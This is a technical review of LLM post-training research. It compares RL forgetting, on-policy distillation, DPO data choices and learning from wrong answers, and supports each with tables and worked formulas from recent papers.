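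Reinforcement learning has turned out to cause more forgetting than the first studies suggested. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected that some earlier tests used datasets released two to seven years before the models, so the models' pretraining data may have included similar material. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five newer tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts. The table shows the model's average accuracy on each task immediately after training on that task and again after training on all five.

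| Method | Right after each task (%) | After all five tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than SFT, but GSPO lost 14 points. Luo and colleagues attribute this loss to the usual KL penalty, which compares the trained model with the reference model on the new task's prompts, while forgetting depends on how behaviour changes on old prompts. They proved that if a task's score runs from zero to one, it can fall by at most $\sqrt{Hd/2}$, where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and $d$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. With 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the score can fall by at most 0.1. The divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues measured on the new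 task can be used to estimate $d$ only when the two tasks are similar. CPO approximates the missing constraint on old prompts by discouraging changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. CPO and GSPO both train on the model's own samples, so CPO's lead comes from controlling which parts of the model change.

### On-policy distillation

A model can also learn from its own samples without preference pairs or rewards for whole answers. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger model (the teacher) calculates the probability it would have given each token. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) writes the method as reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each token:

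$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. The reward, averaged over the student's answers, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher in the situations the student reaches. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3 and training makes it less likely. On-policy distillation therefore has a negative gradient, even though nobody has marked any answer as worse than another.

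On-policy distillation can take much less processor time than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 developers for an 8-billion-parameter model that initially scored 55.0 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in about 1,800 hours. Both methods used the model's own answers, so the difference in results comes from the feedback, which covers every token in distillation but only the whole answer in reinforcement learning.

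A comparison with SFT on a teacher's answers is more informative about the effect of whose answers are used. Thinking Machines started from an 8B model that scored 60 percent on the same competition after SFT on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70 percent with about 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT would have needed about two million prompts in total, and 9 to 30 times as much computation, to match that, but this is an extrapolation from the SFT curve. The comparison also doesn't isolate the source of the answers, because only distillation has a negative gradient.

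Another experiment shows how outside answers and the model's own can complement each other. Thinking Machines wanted Qwen3-8B to learn the contents of internal company documents. The model could only guess at these, so the knowledge had to come from outside. Training on a mix of documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18 to 36 percent, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 percent. The researchers then used on-policy distillation to train the model on its own answers to ordinary chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The instruction-following score recovered to 83 percent, and the document score rose further, to 41 percent.

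A higher-scoring teacher doesn't always help. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for success: the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't already seen in training. A poorly matched teacher may also bring back forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives this for models that act as their own teachers after receiving extra information, but the derivation depends on the disputed rule that forgetting rises with KL divergence.

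### Gains without fresh samples

The main objection to the third view is that DPO can improve a model without any new samples. In Tajwar and colleagues' offline experiments, DPO and SFT used the same fixed preference data, and DPO did much better whenever good answers were unlikely. Geng and colleagues' 8B model got worse after SFT on its own answers, but it improved after DPO on pairs that preferred those same answers to a smaller model's. Both runs favored the 8B model's own answers, so the source of those answers cannot explain the difference. In their largest experiment, the student wrote neither answer in the pairs, and its average score still rose by about six points.

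Tajwar and colleagues accept that contrasts work offline, and treat them as a second way to get mode-seeking behaviour. They prove that for any model there is some dataset on which training with a negative gradient separates the preferred and rejected answers at least as well as training without one. They don't prove that a typical preference dataset is such a dataset.

Supporters of the third view can reply that offline contrasts improve the target task but weaken other abilities, as SimPO did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment. Geng and colleagues' results only partly support this, since their model became less safe but improved on a broad set of benchmarks. Fresh samples can also improve training on contrasts. Pan and colleagues raised DPO's win rate by almost five points by including the model's own answers for a tenth of the prompts.

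Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Tajwar and colleagues measured how well a model learns a task, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured what else it loses. Chen and colleagues' Countdown experiment with Llama 3.1 8B measured both. REINFORCE and GRPO both trained on the model's own answers, and neither caused forgetting. But GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, gained 60.4 points, while REINFORCE gained 7.5. The source of the answers cannot explain this difference, since it was the same for both methods. The negative gradient may not explain all of it either, because GRPO's baseline also makes the updates less noisy.

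## Does the quality of the preferred answer limit what the model can learn?

Pan and colleagues found that better preferred answers improve DPO far more than a wider quality gap does. They claim that improving the preferred answers helps more than worsening the rejected ones. They also think it unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to give much better answers than the preferred ones in its data. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Their experiments mostly test the first, because they compare trained models with one another and not with the preferred answers. Geng and colleagues found that the preferred answers can be weak as long as the rejected ones are weaker still. Their results count mainly against the second claim.

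### The same starting model on the same benchmarks

Both teams started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the disagreement can't be due to the starting model. They also shared five benchmarks. The table shows how many points DPO added to the model's score on each.

| Preferred / rejected answers | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan: best / worst | +23.8 | +15.4 | +3.6 | +3.1 | +2.7 |
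| Pan: low / worst | +13.1 | +9.3 | +2.5 | +2.2 | −0.7 |
| Geng: Qwen 2.5 3B / 1.5B | +23.9 | +10.9 | +7.4 | +7.3 | +3.3 |
| Geng: Llama 3.2 3B / 1B | +12.7 | +7.4 | +5.5 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Geng: Qwen 2.5 1.5B / 0.5B | +3.6 | +5.3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

Training on answers from two small Qwen models helped as much on AlpacaEval 2 as training on Pan and colleagues' best answers, and more on mathematics and instruction following. The comparison is imperfect because Geng and colleagues used about six times as many prompts, and the two teams' scores for the starting model differ by up to four points. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't get better than the answers it learns from. Qwen 2.5 3B wins only 17.8 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The 8B model started at 12.2 percent, so imitating the 3B model perfectly would have added 5.6 points, but DPO added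 23.9.

The choice of benchmark also affects how much the quality of the preferred answers seems to matter. Improving Pan and colleagues' preferred answers from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only about one point each on GSM8K and IFEval. Geng and colleagues judge their datasets by an average over 11 benchmarks, in which 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 count for about one point, so a large effect on Pan and colleagues' main measure could almost disappear in that average. Pan and colleagues also defined quality with a reward model, which predicts the kind of judge preferences that AlpacaEval 2 measures. The quality they varied may therefore be closer to what AlpacaEval 2 measures than to what the other benchmarks do.

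The two teams also measured quality differently. In Geng and colleagues' data, improving the preferred answers stopped helping much once they reached about the student's own level. Pan and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt against one another, so their low tier could be above or below that level. Their narrowest gap was 1.3 points on a reward model's scale, while Geng and colleagues' plateau begins at 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and nobody has converted one scale to the other. If all of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already on the plateau, both teams would expect little benefit from widening them.

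### An illustration from DPO's optimum

Pan and colleagues base the ceiling on their formula for DPO's optimum, which multiplies the reference distribution by the ratio of preferred to rejected answers, raised to the power $1/\beta$. A simple hypothetical case, with numbers borrowed from Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, shows when the formula implies a ceiling.

Let $z$ be some quantity in an answer that follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is 5.9 in the reference model, 3 in the preferred answers and 2 in the rejected ones. SFT on the preferred answers moves the model's mean towards 3. For DPO, the ratio of preferred to rejected answers is

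$$\frac{\pi_w(z)}{\pi_l(z)} = \frac{e^{-(z-3)^2/2}}{e^{-(z-2)^2/2}} \propto e^{z}$$

which grows without limit as $z$ increases. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(z) \propto e^{-(z-5.9)^2/2}\; e^{z/\beta} \propto e^{-(z-5.9-1/\beta)^2/2}$$

This is again a normal distribution with variance 1, but its mean is $5.9 + 1/\beta$, or 6.9 at $\beta = 1$ and 15.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. The preferred and rejected means affect the result only through their difference, so means of 103 and 102 would give the same optimum.

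If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the rejected and reference distributions cancel. The optimum is then exactly the preferred distribution, with its mean of 3, and the ceiling returns. At smaller values of $\beta$ it disappears. If the preferred answers had a mean of 7, the optimum's mean would be 7 at $\beta = 1$ but 16.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. Pan and colleagues note that developers often use values between 0.03 and 0.1. In their special form of online DPO, where the rejected answers are always fresh samples from the current model, the ceiling remains even at small values of $\beta$, because the pairs no longer contain a difference to learn from once the model's answers match the preferred ones.

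The illustration is simplified. A mean of 15.9 lies almost 13 standard deviations above the preferred answers, so no dataset would contain an answer like it. The formula extends a trend beyond the range of the data, where a real network may generalize differently. Training also stops long before the optimum, and real answers differ in many qualities at once. In the actual experiment, SFT lowered the count to 4.4 and DPO raised it to 81, so the formula gives the correct direction of each change but can't be used to predict its size.

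The result also depends on the two distributions having equal variances. Suppose the preferred answers vary less, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. An answer with $z = 6$ is then about twice as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, because the rejected distribution has the wider tail. The ratio now peaks at $z = 4$, and at its optimum DPO would lower the model's mean $z$ from 5.9 to 4.95 at $\beta = 1$ and to 4.17 at $\beta = 0.1$, even though the preferred answers still have a higher average $z$ than the rejected ones. Whether weak pairs raise or lower a strong model's mean $z$ therefore depends on how the two kinds of answers compare at the model's own level, which can't be determined from the gap between their averages alone.

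### Better writers or worse rejected answers in Olmo 3

The same question arose in *Olmo 3*, when the team was building preference data for its general chat model. The team first updated an older recipe, in which a judge ranks answers from many models, by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the answers. The average score didn't improve. The team suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, which left too little contrast. They therefore made sure to include answers from weaker models and always used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. The table separates AlpacaEval 2 from the other eight benchmarks.

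| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| Older recipe | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| Newer judge and writers | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| The same, with weaker writers added | 44.4 | 57.8 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| Both of the last two kinds | 49.8 | 61.7 |

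On AlpacaEval 2, the newer judge and writers raised the score by 12.3 points and using worse rejected answers added nothing, much as Pan and colleagues would predict. On the other eight benchmarks, the newer judge and writers lowered scores by 1.7 points, while worse rejected answers raised them by 2.3, which fits Geng and colleagues' view better. Both patterns appeared in one project with one starting model, so the choice of benchmark probably explains much of the disagreement. However, the developers changed the judge and the writers together, so better preferred answers may not explain all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2.

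The 200,000 pairs for the 7B reasoning model came from the same two Qwen3 models. On ten benchmarks, the 32B model averages 83.2 and the 0.6B model 35.1, while the 7B student started at 70.3. Yet SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered the student's score on every benchmark, and its average fell to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9, with gains on seven benchmarks and losses on three.

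The developers conjecture that the 32B model's answers were worse than the student's earlier SFT data. That data came largely from two other strong reasoning models, and the developers had automatically checked many of the programming and instruction-following answers. If the developers are right, a model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how useful its answers are for imitation. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, SFT helped whenever the model that wrote the answers was stronger than the student, but that student had not already learned from millions of reasoning examples.

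More pairs did not always raise the chat model's scores. Its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while its scores on AIME 2024 were still rising. The developers therefore chose the dataset size by experiment.

### Pairs with almost no gap

If the gap in quality between the two answers drives learning, pairs of nearly equal answers should be of little use to DPO. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew three sets of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with large, medium and small differences in rating. DPO worked best on the pairs with large differences and worst on those with small ones. Labelling errors may be part of the reason, since a judge is more likely to choose the wrong answer when the two are close in quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that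 if the labels for a pair are wrong more often than right, DPO pushes the model towards the worse answer.

Many developers discard such pairs. Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, instead runs DPO on the clear pairs first, from the largest difference to the smallest, and then SFT on the preferred answers of the closest pairs. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a Llama-3 8B model that had already gone through SFT on ordinary chat data.

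| Training on UltraFeedback | Win rate, corrected for length (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| SFT on all preferred answers | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| MixDPO, SFT on the closest tenth | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, SFT on the closest half | 3.8 | 2.6 |

SFT on all the preferred answers ruined the model, although DPO with the same answers more than doubled its corrected win rate. Pang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's creators designed it for comparisons, so its preferred answers are often not good enough to imitate. Their results mostly fit this explanation. A small amount of SFT on these answers helped after DPO, but a large amount cancelled the gain. With a Mistral model, however, SFT on all the preferred answers raised the corrected win rate slightly, from 2.4 to 2.9 percent.

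Pan and colleagues also used UltraFeedback's prompts, but they added answers from other sources and kept only the best of five for each prompt. SFT on these preferred answers nearly tripled the win rate. Together, the two results suggest that whether SFT can replace DPO depends heavily on how carefully the preferred answers were selected. MixDPO's advantage is less certain, because it scored 16.6 percent on another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, while ordinary DPO scored 20.4 percent.

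Pang and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of absolute quality by running DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same rating. Llama's corrected win rate was 2.7 percent with pairs of good answers and 2.9 percent with pairs of poor ones. Mistral's was 4.2 percent with good pairs and 3.3 percent with poor ones. They conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, but the differences are small and go in opposite directions for the two models. This test can't show which of the two views is right, because Pan and colleagues' formula also predicts that DPO learns nothing when the preferred and rejected answers have the same distribution, however good they are.

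### Choosing two answers from many

A developer who samples many answers from the model can control both the quality of the preferred answer and the gap between it and the rejected one. The usual rule is to prefer the answer with the highest reward and reject the one with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this rule stops working as the number of samples grows. Going from 5 to 200 samples per prompt did not steadily improve four Llama and Mistral models on AlpacaEval 2, and sometimes made them worse.

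To find a better rule, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards of the 200 answers to each prompt. They picked the answers with the highest and lowest rewards and the five closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, then trained each model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best preferred answers were at the maximum or at $\mu + 2\sigma$, and the best rejected ones were at $\mu - 2\sigma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preferring $\mu + 2\sigma$ to $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave a win rate of 48.2 percent, about three points higher than the usual rule.

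Changing only the rejected answer from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu + \sigma$ lowered that win rate by 13.6 points, to 34.6 percent. Pan and colleagues had found a difference of only about one point when the preferred answers were identical. Xiao and colleagues' narrow gap was one standard deviation of a single model's answers, which may be much smaller than any gap Pan and colleagues tested. Better preferred answers also raised the win rate when the rejected answer was at $\mu - 2\sigma$.

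The very worst answers were less useful as rejected answers. Pairs of the best and worst answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 samples may have an obvious defect that the model can learn to recognize without learning much about good answers. They recommend using the best of all the samples as the preferred answer and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, though with normally distributed rewards it would on average lie only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, so the rule evidently works without much precision. With this rule, more samples did improve the models, up to a point.

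Even the benefit of using the model's own answers depends on the quality of the other data. Pan and colleagues gained almost five points by mixing in the model's own answers, but only 1.9 points when the preferred answers were of low quality.

### When each claim holds

The evidence supports Pan and colleagues' claim about the importance of the preferred answer's quality when the gap between preferred and rejected answers is already wide and results are measured by a judge's ratings of chat answers. Their ceiling on what the model can learn applies to SFT but not to DPO in general. In theory, it does apply to DPO when the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, or when they are always fresh samples from the current model.

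Weak preferred answers can be enough if they are not far below the student's own level, the rejected answers are clearly worse, and training stops before it overshoots. The two answers must also differ mainly in quality. Curci and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the pair of writers used for Olmo 3, were among the pairs that on average did not improve a small OLMo 2 model. The preferred answers came from a strong model and the rejected ones from a much weaker one, but the preferred answers were also longer 81 percent of the time.

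An experiment that could decide between the views would vary the quality of the preferred answers separately from the gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers. It would score all of these answers, and the student's own, on one scale. The preferred answers would be below, at or above the student's level, with a narrow, medium or wide gap at each level, which makes nine datasets. Many models would contribute both preferred and rejected answers, matched for length and format, so that the student couldn't learn to recognize the writer. For each dataset, the researchers would tune $\beta$, the learning rate and the stopping point, repeat the training with several random seeds, and run SFT on the preferred answers for comparison.

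They would then have the same judge score the trained student's answers to new prompts, alongside answers from the sources of the preferred answers. If the preferred answers set a ceiling, the student should not do much better than those sources in any of the nine conditions. If the gap is enough, a student trained on wide-gap pairs should improve even when the preferred answers are below its starting level. Pan and colleagues' comparison of two levels of quality with two sizes of gap comes closest to this design, but it doesn't rate the student on the same scale as the answers.

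## What models learn from wrong answers

A model trained on a preference pair learns from the preferred and rejected answers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. This is easier with multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, because a program can identify the wrong answers and researchers can then train on those alone.

A right answer gives little information about the alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning on it lowers the probability of all of them, whether they are plausible mistakes, nonsense or equally correct. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer targets one particular mistake, but doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

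### Near misses and unlikelihood training

The idea that a well-chosen mistake can teach more than another good example goes back to Patrick Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). In his recorded lecture *Learning* (2010), Winston explained it with a program that learns what an arch is from arrangements of toy blocks. The program is given an arch, then a near miss, the same arrangement but with the two supports touching. Because that is the only difference, the program can infer that the supports of an arch must not touch. If the second arrangement had differed in three ways, the program could not have determined which difference mattered.

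Language model researchers took up negative examples to deal with repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that when a model always chose the most likely next token, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. They kept the usual loss on the correct next token and added a penalty for a set $C$ of unwanted tokens, such as words that had already appeared:

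$$-\sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

This penalty pushes down an unwanted token's score with strength $p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The push weakens as the token becomes less likely, whereas SFT in reverse would push with strength $1-p$ and get stronger. In a second version, the model wrote its own continuations and the penalty applied to phrases it had repeated, so it trained on its own mistakes. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) later pointed out that the first version can also raise the probability of irrelevant tokens.

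### One copy for right answers and one for wrong

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the two kinds of answers completely. They trained two copies of a model with ordinary SFT, one on right answers and the other on wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question $q$, they scored each option $a$ by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two copies, or equivalently by the difference between its log-likelihoods:

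$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_{+}(a \mid q) - \log \pi_{-}(a \mid q)$$

The method is called Likra, for likelihood ratio. Both copies of the model learn by imitation, and the subtraction happens only when they choose an answer, so no step has a negative gradient.

One of their training questions asks which substance is a compound, with table salt as the right answer and salt water as a tempting wrong one. The log-likelihoods below are invented to show how the method can correct a mistake.

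| Option | Right-answer copy | Wrong-answer copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | −2.2 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Salt water | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The right-answer copy alone would select salt water. The wrong-answer copy assigns salt water a much higher probability than table salt, so the difference between the two copies favours table salt.

The main experiments used ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model must choose the most sensible ending to a short description. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

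| Model | Test | Before | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

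Training Mistral-7B on right answers only raised its ARC-Challenge score by an average of less than one point for each doubling of the data. With Likra, most of the improvement came suddenly, between 64 and 256 examples. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points with only eight more training steps.

The right answers were almost unnecessary. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the copy trained on right answers with the original model, which had not been fine-tuned, the learning curve had a similar shape, with the same jump, and accuracy stayed far above that of SFT on right answers.

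The Likra experiments also varied the wrong answers. Some came from the same question, some from other science questions, and some from unrelated tests, such as "is playing the piano" as the answer to the question about compounds. The more plausible the wrong answers were, the better Likra did, which fits Winston's view of near misses. But even unrelated text raised accuracy to about 70 percent, higher than SFT on right answers alone.

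### What the likelihood ratio may be measuring

A few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model the facts it needs to answer different questions in the test. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had this knowledge, and that wrong answers taught it to separate true statements from ones that merely sound plausible. In support, they found that fine-tuning a copy of the model only on wrong answers made the right answers to new questions less likely.

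The ratio could also help in a simpler way, by reducing the effect of how common a phrase is. A language model gives a common phrase a high likelihood whether or not it is true. Both copies do this, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels much of the effect, just as subtracting the reference model's log-probability does in DPO. The result with unrelated text supports this explanation, because an answer about playing the piano can't help a model recognize mistakes in chemistry. The further rise from 70 to 81 percent with near misses suggests that plausible wrong answers help in some way beyond this cancellation.

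Hamdan and Yuret's comparison with SFT changes both the training data and the method of choosing an answer. A useful control, which they did not try, would be to score each option by dividing the probability the right-answer copy gives it by the probability the original model gives it. This would cancel out surface plausibility without training on wrong answers.

On HellaSwag, the wrong-answer copy may have learned to imitate the style of machine-written text. A language model generated the test's wrong endings, while the right ones come from real captions and how-to articles. The ratio could therefore be detecting machine-written text rather than mistakes, which could explain part of the rise to 96 percent. This can't explain the results on ARC-Challenge, whose wrong options come from exam questions, though exam writers may also have habits that make their wrong options recognizable. Scoring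 the options without the questions would show how much of the accuracy comes from wording alone.

Even if the knowledge explanation is correct, the experiment shows only that wrong answers help a model recognize right answers, not that they help it write them. Likra can't easily generate text because it uses two separate copies of the model, so Hamdan and Yuret suggest using it to check answers, including for hallucinations.

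### Training only against mistakes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested training on wrong answers that the model wrote itself. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH. In each round, the model wrote eight new solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the training only raised the probability of the right solutions, while the other only lowered the probability of the wrong ones.

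They measured the results with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model writes $n$ solutions to a problem and $c$ of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. The final score is the average over all problems.

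With many attempts, pass@k depends heavily on how diverse a model's attempts are. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50 percent with one attempt. With eight attempts, the first scores 99.6 percent and the second still scores 50. The difference matters to anyone who can check several attempts and keep a correct one. It also matters for later reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to reinforce.

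The table shows results for one, 16 and 256 attempts on MATH and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 16 | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 | AIME, 16 | AIME, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
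| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| Both, right solutions at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

Training only against wrong solutions, without directly reinforcing right ones, raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points. The trained model matched or beat the starting model at every number of attempts up to 256. Most of the ties were at high numbers of attempts, where the starting model already solved nearly every problem. On AIME, the trained model's lead at 256 attempts was two problems.

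Reinforcing only right solutions also improved accuracy on the first attempt, but with four or more attempts at each MATH problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. With 256 attempts, it failed on 8.8 percent of the problems, compared with 3.1 percent before training. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, dropped quickly, while training against wrong solutions kept entropy close to its original level.

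In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, so that it answered without first reasoning at length. Training against wrong solutions raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent the model reached with thinking on. GRPO did equally well, but reinforcing only right solutions did not improve accuracy.

### Why the two halves behave differently

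Suppose that partway through a solution, the model can continue in three ways. Methods A and B are right, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and method C is wrong, with probability 0.4. Reinforcing a method has the same effect on the scores as an SFT step, so reinforcing A raises its score by 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. Penalizing a method has the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues' formulas include an extra factor, but it doesn't change the relative sizes of the score changes within a step.

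| Step | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce A | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Reinforce B | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Penalize C | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average, reinforcing right solutions | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| Average, penalizing wrong solutions | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.24 |

Reinforcing one right answer, A, lowers the score of another right answer, B. Penalizing a wrong answer, C, raises both, and raises A more because A was already more likely. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain their results. Training against mistakes keeps the model's existing preferences among the alternatives, while reinforcing a right solution shifts probability to it from the others. The penalized solutions are also ones the model was fairly likely to write, and penalizing those is safer than penalizing text it would almost never produce.

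The last two rows of the table, which weight each step by how often it would occur, complicate this explanation. Their averages are identical because making right solutions more likely is the same as making wrong ones less likely. The large differences in Zhu and colleagues' results must therefore come from training on a limited number of samples, and from details such as taking several steps on each batch and limiting large changes.

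Training on a limited number of samples can plausibly explain the loss of diversity. Suppose a model always solves a problem, using method A half the time and method B the other half. If five of its eight sampled solutions use A and three use B, reinforcing all eight makes A more likely. The model will then probably use A more often in the next round, and over many rounds such accidents can nearly eliminate B. Training only against mistakes would not update the model here, because it makes none.

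When all eight solutions are wrong, the model learns nothing from a method that reinforces only right solutions. It also learns nothing from GRPO, because all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Penalizing the eight failures at least makes the model more likely to try something else, but it doesn't show which alternative is right. This may be part of the reason Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline when they trained only against mistakes for hundreds of steps. Giving right solutions one-tenth of the usual weight prevented the decline and produced the best overall results in the table.

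The experiments used only Qwen models, which were already good at mathematics. Penalizing wrong answers can shift probability among methods a model already knows, so a model that knows no right method would probably gain much less.

### Imitating wrong solutions

SFT on wrong solutions raises their probability, but it can still improve a model because a long solution with a wrong final answer may contain many correct steps.

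*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 right solutions with fine-tuning it on 19,000 wrong solutions to the same problems, all written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, the model scored 52.8 percent after training on the right solutions and 41.7 percent after training on the wrong ones. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 10.0 percent. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on correct final answers. The model could learn from both sets to work through a problem at length, check its results and try another method.

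One wrong solution in their data adds up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly finds that there are 14 of them, from 105 to 196, but then adds 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which leads to a total of 2,093. Later it adds the numbers one by one and gets the correct total, 2,107, but then returns to the faulty calculation. Penalizing the whole solution would discourage the correct steps along with the error.

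Yang and colleagues therefore split wrong solutions into steps and had two judge models mark each one. The steps that both judges accepted contained about 22 percent of the tokens. The researchers halved the penalty on these steps when training a different 14-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its average on four mathematics and programming tests rose from 66.1 to 68.5, compared with 67.4 when they penalized all steps equally. SFT on only the model's own correct solutions lowered the average to 64.6 and the AIME 2024 score from 70.6 to 62.9. The researchers suspect that these solutions were worse than the DeepSeek-R1 solutions the model had already learned from.

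Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported in *Learning from Mistakes* that SFT on wrong solutions can work better than SFT on right ones. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was correct, and trained five models on each set. The table shows average scores on mathematics and on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Mathematics, right | Mathematics, wrong | General, right | General, wrong |
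|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

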